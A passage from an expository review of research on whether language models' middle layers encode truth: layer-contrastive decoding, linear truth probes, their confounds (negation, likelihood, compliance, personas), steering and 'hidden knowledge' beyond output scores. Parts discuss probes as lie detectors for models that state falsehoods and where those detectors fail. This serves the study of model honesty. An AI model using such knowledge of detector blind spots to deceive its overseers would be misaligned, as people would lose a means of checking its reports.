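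They attribute the weak results to the middle layers not favouring the right answer on rare facts either, so that subtracting those layers' scores adds noise. This fits the questions about obscure subjects, where the right answer's first token typically ranked 42nd in Mistral-7B's predictions and 16th in Qwen's. It fits the TriviaQA questions less well, because the right token typically ranked fifth or sixth there. The models may have encoded some of those answers and still assigned a high probability to a wrong one.

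### Weak contrasts and newer variants

Yu and colleagues suggest that the early layer's prediction often contains almost no information, which is a more basic problem. They measured each prediction's entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly across tokens. Over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, predictions from the early layers that DoLa chose in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final layer. The highest possible entropy for the model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, so the early predictions were close to giving every token the same probability. On average, fewer than one of the final layer's top 25 tokens was also in the early layer's top 25.

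Subtracting a nearly uniform prediction lowers every token's score by about the same amount, so the ranking barely changes. The prediction may be nearly uniform because DoLa's formula, as written, applies the unembedding directly to the middle state, without the rescaling that the logit lens includes.

DoLa may instead have changed this model's written answers so much because it is usually used with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The TruthfulQA prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment", so if the penalty covers the prompt, it would discourage that reply. Chuang and colleagues reported the penalty's separate effect on only two benchmarks, both of which test reasoning.

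The choice of early layer is also less flexible than it sounds. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the JSD rule consistently picked the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 in the upper half and layer 0 in the lower half. Sakai and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaMA-7B, where DoLa picked layer 16 for over 80% of TruthfulQA cases.

Several newer methods try to get a better contrast. Yu and colleagues' PruneCD runs the model a second time with a few layers removed and subtracts that prediction from the full model's. The pruned model still runs its other layers, and it shared an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. With PruneCD, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked the best TruthfulQA answer first 42.8% of the time, up from 38.6%, and its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. Its TriviaQA score rose by only half a point. Its combined score for written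 answers more than doubled to 79.0%, but the model often wrote "I have no comment" followed by a short reason, which the judges counted as both true and informative.

Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's formula but choose the early layer based on attention. One version picks the layer whose attention is concentrated on the fewest tokens. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the weight on true answers from DoLa's 56.5% to 62.8%, but the model ranked the best answer first slightly less often. In Mistral-7B, the differences were 0.1 points or less, and results on FACTOR were mixed. The researchers tested only multiple-choice questions.

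*Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes another variant, SLED, which uses the differences between early and final scores to adjust the final scores gradually. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) had to search for new settings for each recent model it ran SLED on, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the contrast and how much from the tuning.

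### What the contrast can locate

DoLa treats the early layer as the less truthful one, so even when it makes answers more truthful, the gain isn't evidence that the early layer holds a truth missing from the output. At most, it suggests that the later layers made the prediction more truthful, but not by enough.

One of Chuang and colleagues' controls weakens even that reading. They replaced the early layer with the embedding layer, whose state at the last position depends only on the last token, so it contains nothing about the question. In LLaMA-7B, the weight on true answers still rose to 61.7%, compared with 63.8% for DoLa. Always contrasting with layer 30, just before the end of the network, raised it to 68.3%. If facts entered at a particular depth, contrasting with layers before and after it should give very different results. The contrast with the embedding layer may work mainly by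 suppressing words that tend to follow the previous word regardless of the question.

A null result is equally weak evidence about the middle layers. The early exit may be too flat to change anything, the filter may exclude every alternative, or the state may hold the fact in a form that the unembedding can't read. Huang and colleagues' own probes found information about whether an answer was right in the middle layers that the paper describes as lacking rare facts. They trained the probes to separate confident right answers from confident errors in versions of Mistral-7B, and the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81 at layers 16 and 24. The probes didn't test whether the states retain the right answer, though the paper also cites them as evidence that the states don't. A probe could detect that an answer was likely to be wrong, perhaps only because the subject was unfamiliar, whether or not the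 states held any information about which answer was right.

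## Do probes on middle layers read truth or something that goes with it?

The lenses and the layer contrasts can find only information in a middle layer's state that takes the form of words the model might say. Probes don't have this limit, but a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and true sentences differ from false ones in more than their truth. True sentences are also usually more probable, for instance, and closer to what an assistant is supposed to say.

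### How to train a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher might collect a few thousand sentences such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). The model reads each sentence, and the researcher saves the hidden state at one layer and one token. This is usually the last token, because attention heads look only backwards and no earlier position has access to the whole sentence. With h for the saved state, the probe computes

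p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the sentence is true. Training leaves the language model unchanged and sets only the number b and the list of weights w, which is the truth direction.

There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until p matches the labels as closely as possible. The other method takes the average state of the true sentences and subtracts the average state of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the two can disagree. In an invented example with states of only two numbers, truth moves the state along (1, 0), and the fame of the sentence's subject moves it along (1, 1):

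| Sentence | State | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous subject | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, obscure subject | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, famous subject | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, obscure subject | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The true sentences average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction of truth. It classifies badly here because it ranks a false sentence about a famous subject above a true one about an obscure subject. Logistic regression would find (1, −1), which sorts all four correctly by cancelling out fame. But pushing a state along (1, −1) would change the model's record of fame as well as truth, so logistic regression is a worse guide to how this model stores truth, even though it classifies more accurately.

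A probe trained on a list of sentences about cities may do well on new sentences from that list because it has learned something about cities rather than truth. Researchers therefore usually test the probe on topics that were absent from training.

### The first results

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used 6,084 sentences on six topics, from cities to chemical elements. They trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The probe was a small nonlinear network that read activations at the end of each sentence in each of two 32-layer models. They also had OPT-6.7b write 245 sentences, which three people fact-checked.

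| Layer | OPT-6.7b, accuracy | LLaMA2-7b, accuracy | OPT-6.7b on its own sentences, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65.2% | 83.0% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 71.0% | 80.6% | 0.72 |
| 24 | 68.9% | 76.2% | 0.74 |
| 28 | 65.1% | 73.2% | 0.76 |
| 32 (last) | 64.5% | 71.1% | 0.76 |

When Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it directly, its accuracy was about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier of the same design also scored about 54% on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the sentences doesn't reveal the answers.

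Marks and Tegmark looked for the signal more carefully in three LLaMA-2 models, first using activation patching to find where it might be. They gave the model "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from a run about Toronto. Replacing states in any of three groups moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. One group was at the city's name, and another was at the final token, where the unembedding already gave "true". The third was at the statement's last word and full stop, and they suspected that these states stored a judgement of the whole statement.

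They then plotted the states at the full stop, with no question about truth in the prompt. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements separated along the directions in which the states varied most. Probes also transferred between very different subjects. In both models, a probe trained on number comparisons was over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Transfer was weaker in the 7-billion-parameter model.

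Tracking truth could help a language model predict text because, as Azaria and Mitchell point out, different words tend to follow a falsehood than a true statement. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to go on to call this a past misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts. Much later it began to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of later tokens. But this training rewards tracking whether the surrounding text is reliable, which is close to tracking truth but would differ from it in, say, a long passage by a flat-earther.

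### How deep the signal lies

In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements differ little in the early layers, then quickly become clearly separated in the early-middle layers. Statements of the form "both A and B" separate somewhat later. Marks and Tegmark probed this model at layer 15 of 40. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results on prepared sentences at layers 16 and 20 of 32, though they tested no layer below 16. In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, von Klinski and colleagues used ten probes at layers between 18 and 36. For most probes, they chose the earliest layer with the top validation score, which slightly favours shallow layers.

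The signal therefore usually rises in the first third of the network, peaks at or below the middle and then declines slowly. Azaria and Mitchell expected the last layers to be less useful because they mostly prepare the next token. But the right-hand column of their table shows that the signal on OPT's own sentences was strongest near the end. They had no explanation for this.

In these experiments the models read sentences that someone else had written, or that they had already finished writing. The probe came before the output only in the sense of depth. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, examined position in the text too. They let four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions freely and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. Earlier work had mostly read the last token of the reply or of the prompt. They instead used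 the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table shows the AUROC for two chat models:

| Position of the probe | Trivia, Mistral-7B | Trivia, Llama-3-8B | Maths, Mistral-7B | Maths, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

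Middle to later layers usually worked best. Only the first row comes before the answer in the text. At that point there is no statement yet that could be true or false, so the probe can at most indicate whether the model is likely to get this question right.

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether a probe trained on one of ten tasks worked on the others. Most probes scored above chance, but in most cases the model's confidence in its output predicted correctness about as well. The probes did better mainly when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have many separate signals for correctness instead of a universal one.

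That need not contradict the transfer from numbers to Spanish, because the two studies used probes to detect different things. Marks and Tegmark's statements were so easy that the models had very probably learned which were true. Orgad and colleagues' questions were often hard, so the probe had to detect whether the model had learned the answer. A model could have one direction that marks statements as true and still have no general signal that its own answer is correct.

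### Is it just likelihood?

Pretraining teaches a language model which text is probable, and true sentences are often more probable than false ones, so truth probes may be detecting probability. Marks and Tegmark tested this idea with negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, though France makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability had a correlation of −0.63 across their negated city statements and −0.89 across negated Spanish translations, compared with 0.85 and 0.95 for the versions without negation.

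They also trained a probe on nonfactual text that ended in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. This likelihood probe did well on the plain Spanish statements but worse than chance on sets where true sentences are improbable. Probes trained on both plain and negated facts were accurate on both kinds, so they must detect something besides likelihood.

This evidence shows that some probes detect more than likelihood, at least on short, clear statements. Other researchers have trained lie detectors on quite different examples, and several of those do track likelihood.

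### The trouble with "not"

Negated sentences are a known weakness of Azaria and Mitchell's method. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt it for a 60-layer LLaMA model, and its accuracy on negated scientific facts was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the facts in the test, raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

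A probe that scores well below 50% must have picked up something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it is how closely the things a sentence mentions are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether a sentence affirms or denies the link between them.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a simple geometry. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The hidden state is then roughly

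h ≈ average + τ · t_G + τ · q · t_P

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P a direction that flips with negation. Affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. A probe that has learned the first direction and meets negated statements gets a signal of

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

So the probe still works if t_G is longer than t_P, fails if they are equally long, and reverses if t_P is longer. This also accounts for why Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B the directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, at right angles further up, and aligned in later ones, as if t_G grew with depth until it dominated. It is less clear why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes reversed near the top of their model, where t_G ought to be strong. They used a nonlinear probe and an older model, and read the last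 word instead of the full stop, any of which might matter.

The remedy is to train on both kinds of sentence, so that t_P cancels out. *Truth is Universal* reports that a method built on this idea reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios, where ordinary logistic regression reached 79%. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in Llama and Gemma models. But the researchers say they cannot rule out that t_G is a mixture of other features, which some new kind of text could separate.

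### Easy sentences

Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false sentences by taking a fact from the wrong row of a table. One sentence describes the whale as having "a long, tubular snout" and being good at digging up termites. Noticing such a mismatch is much easier than knowing whether a sentence is true, and models' actual errors are rarely so absurd. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) examines the same problem in experiments on Llama and OPT models.

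Azaria and Mitchell's own figures give the worry some support. On the sentences OPT wrote itself, their probe called about 70% true, when only 48.6% were. Accuracy rose from 56–64% to 65–71% after they used some of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold. They suspect that the probe was accepting anything plausible. However, some of its apparent errors may come from wrong labels. The fact-checkers marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although Azaria and Mitchell say it is true in winter.

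Levinstein and Herrmann point out that better data can only partly solve this problem, because researchers can only use sentences they can label with confidence, and most of those are also widely believed.

### Recall or truth?

The probes may instead detect whether the model is drawing on something it has learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of mistake. A model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model may also give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it has often seen the two names together. It would use the same link to answer correctly that he studied there.

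One study tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 factual questions. To sort the wrong answers, it blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. It called a mistake associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated mistakes and 7,381 unassociated ones.

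In Llama, existing detectors distinguished unassociated mistakes from right answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated mistakes, the AUROC was 0.48 to 0.69, and the low end is no better than guessing. A model trained to decline questions it would have got wrong refused 82% of those that led to unassociated mistakes, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

Some of this follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the mistakes. An associated mistake is by definition one that depends on the subject about as strongly as a right answer does, so we would expect the two to look alike inside the model. They acknowledge this for attention, but show that disrupting the states at the subject's name and at the final token also affects the two in much the same way. For the most popular subjects, 14% of all answers were associated mistakes and 34% were unassociated ones, so nearly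 three in ten errors were of the kind that detectors miss.

A result from Orgad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of response. The probes easily identified questions that drew many different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but were much worse at identifying those where the model kept repeating one wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67.

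These findings count against using probes to catch mistakes more than against using them to read beliefs. If a model has come to treat Chicago as Obama's birthplace, a perfect belief probe *should* mark "born in Chicago" as true. The probe's success with pure guesses is a bigger problem for reading beliefs. It may flag "Portland" only because the model hardly recognises the subject, and that would not help with a model that knows Australia's capital is Canberra but says "Sydney".

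### Truth against its rivals

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests, a study of personas in which they counted a claim as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says. They wrote system prompts for 15 characters. Five are kinds of people who exist in reality (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), five come from fictional worlds (such as a British wizard and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation), and five are historical (such as a medieval physician). Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the default assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses.

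A probe could score perfectly on these answers just by recognising the prompt, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows "You are a helpful assistant." A second comparison therefore puts both answers under the same persona prompt, as if the flat-earther had said each of them. Under that prompt, the true answer is improbable and out of character.

They built three further tests to find out what a failing probe reads instead of truth. In each of them, one rival property points the wrong way:

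- *Likelihood.* The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, most of them answered wrongly, another wrong answer is more probable than the right one.
- *Persona belief.* The system prompt describes a character called Nora, who privately takes 7 × 6 to be 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The probe has to rank 42 above 13.
- *Compliance.* The prompt demands an answer in square brackets to "What is 7+6?" The right answer breaks the rule, "(13)", and the wrong one obeys it, "[11]".

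They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All the probes are linear and differ mainly in their training examples. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false answer as more truthful.

| What the probe learned from | Persona answers, own prompts | Persona answers, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
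|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Simple facts, chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Stories with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
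| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe: facts, plus answers that defy instructions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe fails at least one of the three tests on Llama, and they do worst on the compliance test. Eight of the nine scores on that test are below 0.4. The exception is the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, but it gets persona belief exactly backwards. Most of these probes seem to partly read whether the model is following instructions.

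Many of the failures were worse on the two Gemma models. One probe trained on honesty instructions fell from 0.98 to 0.20 on Gemma 3 when both answers shared a persona prompt. The artificial set-up, in which the model's answers are written for it, is not enough to explain these failures. Seven of the nine earlier probes did better in Llama when von Klinski and colleagues put both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt instead of the persona prompt.

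The "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 passed all three tests with scores of 0.99 or more, but it scored 0.17 on answers given under a shared persona prompt, which means it ranked them mostly backwards. The researchers infer that there are more confounds to find. Another possibility is that the probe detects lying from the character's point of view, since the question is part of the conversation. A flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is round has, in a way, lied.

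The new probe in the last row is a modest variation on the chat-format one. It is trained on plain and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. The main addition is a set of questions where the model is instructed to give a false answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies and label "Yes" as honest, even though "No" follows the instruction and is the more likely reply.

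They added the changes one at a time to measure the effect of each. Moving the plain-text probe from the last word of the statement to the token that ends the assistant's turn, with the same training sentences, raised its score on the persona answers from 0.63 to 0.90. The contrary instructions, added later, raised the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00 and the persona scores to 0.98.

Von Klinski and colleagues admit that the perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to break those links. The persona results are better evidence, because the probe's training included no personas. The probe averaged at least 0.90 on each of the three models, though another probe scored 0.93 to its 0.90 on Gemma 3 when the answers shared a prompt. It did worst on fictional characters, with a low of 0.69 for the wizard on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest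 that the models' training data included so much about fictional worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real one.

So just after a model has denied in character that the Earth is round, its middle layers still hold information that separates the denial from the truth. This favours the view that those layers represent both the truth and the stated answer over the view that a persona leaves only its own beliefs there. But the information may not be about truth, because the answers also differ in style. The assistant's reply about the Moon landing cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the conspiracy theorist's begins "It's obvious that the government faked" it. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and in the style of Wikipedia" among the properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, and these answers don't rule that out.

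### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to his own. A probe might likewise extract truth from a model without reading the model's beliefs. Jain and colleagues' work on sycophancy shows that what can be read from a model can differ from what the model uses, since deleting the directions they could read best had almost no effect at the layer where they read them.

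The direct test is to shift the hidden state along the truth direction and see whether the output changes accordingly. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li and colleagues, 2023) got more truthful answers from a model this way, shifting its activations by a difference of means. Marks and Tegmark note that Li and colleagues used deliberately misleading questions, where a truthful answer also means avoiding a popular misconception. They add that the steering wasn't tested on a different kind of input from the one that supplied the direction, so it could have worked by improving answers to that kind of question.

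Marks and Tegmark therefore took directions from one subject and applied them to another. Their model labelled statements about Spanish words TRUE or FALSE, and they added the direction to the states at the end of each false statement. With D for the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, they measured

effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering brings the false ones to 0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An effect of 1 means that the model treats falsehoods as confidently as real truths. They also ran the reverse test, subtracting the direction from true statements. Each cell gives the effect on false statements, then on true ones:

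| Direction from | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

The truth probes in the first two rows classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the difference of means had far more influence. The example with famous subjects would lead us to expect this difference, which shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction.

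The last row is harder to explain, because a direction derived from random text, with no facts in it, made the model judge false statements true about 70% as well as the truth direction did. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to the 0.95 correlation between truth and likelihood in the plain Spanish statements, but say they don't fully understand it. The model clearly uses something along these directions when it judges a statement. But on these statements, steering towards "true" and steering towards "likely" should have much the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show which one the model uses. Steering on the negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would separate them.

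## Do hidden states hold more knowledge than the output probabilities show?

Ravulapalli and Chadha's example showed that a model's output scores can reveal the right answer even when its top answer is wrong. A probe that corrects the model's mistakes may therefore be finding only information already in the scores. To show that the hidden states hold more, a probe has to outperform the best method that uses only the scores.

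Researchers call that extra part hidden knowledge, though the term doesn't imply that the model hides anything on purpose. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) attributed most disagreements between probes and outputs in models of the time to different ways of arriving at a prediction, and only a few to deception.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea a formal definition. They start from a method S that uses the model to score possible answers to a question. With C for the set of correct answers, in all their wordings, and W for the set of plausible wrong ones, the model's knowledge according to S is the share of pairs that S puts in the right order:

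K(S) = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (|C| × |W|)

K is almost the AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. An external method can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal method can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method has a higher average K on them than every external method, by a statistically significant amount.

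In one example, Gemma-2-9B is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
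| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

To compute P(True), the researchers showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability of the reply that meant "correct". P(True) is an external method because it uses only output probabilities. It does much better than the probability that the model writes the answer, but it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score.

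K depends only on the order of the answers' scores. The probe scored all six answers below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected them all, and it scored "Volvo" only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group".

### A gap of 40%

Gekhman and colleagues asked each of three chat models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) about 1,700 questions. Each question was about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, all of which are hard to guess. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model, and a larger model from another family graded them. They added the reference answer when it was missing from the sample, which happened for 64% of questions.

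They trained a linear probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. Each question was paired with that correct answer and a wrong one sampled from the same model. The probe therefore had to learn to tell right from wrong answers to the same question, whereas a probe trained on a model's ordinary successes and failures may only learn to recognise easy questions. To check that the probe hadn't picked up useful facts from its training data, they trained other classifiers on only the words of the questions and answers. For Qwen3-32B, these classifiers scored about 50%, no better than guessing, while the probe scored 64%.

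The probe had the highest average K for every model and every kind of question. Its K was higher than the best external method's by 14% in Llama, 48% in Mistral and 57% in Gemma, an average of 40%. These gaps are relative, so if the best external method ordered half the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ordered 70% correctly. A smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question, found a gap of 12.5%.

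P(True) was the best external method throughout, which is why Llama's gap was small. The gap would have been much larger if Llama's probe had been compared with the probability of writing each answer. A model can therefore fail to produce an answer that it would accept if someone else proposed it, and most of Llama's apparently hidden knowledge was of this kind.

The probe's K mostly levelled off around layer 11 or 12 of 32 and dropped only slightly at the end. What the probe reads in the middle layers is still there near the top, so these results don't suggest that late layers erase the right answer.

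### Answers the models never wrote

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never written it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only the cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1% and none of the sampled answers was correct.

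These cases suggest that the probe measures more than how likely the model is to write an answer. It could have learned to measure only that, because the right answer was always the model's top choice in the probe's training data. But such a probe would be unlikely to rank an answer first if the model never writes it.

K = 1 means only that a probe ranked the answer above one set of rival answers, though Gekhman and colleagues describe the model as knowing such an answer perfectly. The probe was often wrong elsewhere. When they used it to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. Choosing the answer with the highest probability gave 22.3%, and a perfect judge would have reached 44.3%. They left P(True), the method that came closest to the probe, out of this comparison.

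### How many scores to read

To show hidden knowledge, a probe has to outperform every possible external method, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three. The true gap between the probe and the best external method could be larger or smaller than the one they measured. They call theirs a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge, but a better external method would shrink the gap. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the three external methods involved no training.

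What an external method can recover also depends on how many of the model's scores it reads. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to three models that handle both images and text, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly reflected things that could change the answer, such as blurring. Probes that read more of the top scores could also recover the sphere's size and material, which were not part of the question, and sometimes details of other objects.

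At the last layer, the hidden state and the output scores hold almost the same information. Llama-3-8B's final state is a list of 4,096 numbers, which the unembedding turns into more than 128,000 scores. Since there are far more scores than unknowns, someone with all the scores could normally recover the rescaled state. The only information they couldn't recover is what the model dropped before the last layer. Many companies' interfaces show just the top 20 scores, so much more is hidden from outside users.

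### The model that always said YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used one of the simplest external baselines, the logit margin. They gave models the premises of an argument and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The 600 arguments came from 30 logical structures, each applied to 20 subjects. Every argument appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not".

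Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data. The probe read the hidden state at the answer token, which was always YES and so could not itself distinguish valid from invalid conclusions. The margin between the model's scores for YES and NO, which required no training, reached an AUROC of 0.89.

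For example, suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 3.5 and 3.2, and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.4. All four margins are above zero, so the model outputs YES each time. A threshold of 2.93 instead of zero would classify all four correctly.

That was roughly the threshold Villuri and colleagues found. They fitted it on 29 of the structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin did equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. The model's margins already contained most of the information the probe found, but they were on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

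The offset depends heavily on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and order of options, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), but each model's margin ranked the conclusions about equally well with every prompt. Giving Qwen3-0.6B four worked examples moved its average margin almost exactly to the threshold and raised accuracy to 81.4%, about as much as the fitted threshold had.

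In larger models, little was left for a probe to add:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 95% interval for the advantage at 8 billion parameters barely excludes zero. When the 8-billion-parameter model could write freely, its accuracy fell to 84.8%, mostly because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. Counting those replies as ignorance would have given a probe an apparent advantage of about ten points that had nothing to do with hidden knowledge.

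Some of the probe's score also came from cues other than logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on Qwen3-0.6B still scored 0.82, because many invalid conclusions sound odd on their own. When the invalid conclusion only swapped two roles and was as plausible as the valid one, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. So the model did compute something about whether the conclusion followed, but less than the headline score of 0.96 suggests.

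### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

If a model's answers carry no information, comparing its margin with a probe can show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases, which they call regimes:

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Using the hidden states |
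| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing the probe can supply |

"Concealed" means that the state contains the right verdict, but along a direction that barely affects the difference between the two scores. It doesn't imply that the model intends to hide anything. "Absent" means that a linear probe finds no verdict, though the model might still hold one in a more complicated form, or work it out if it could reason in writing.

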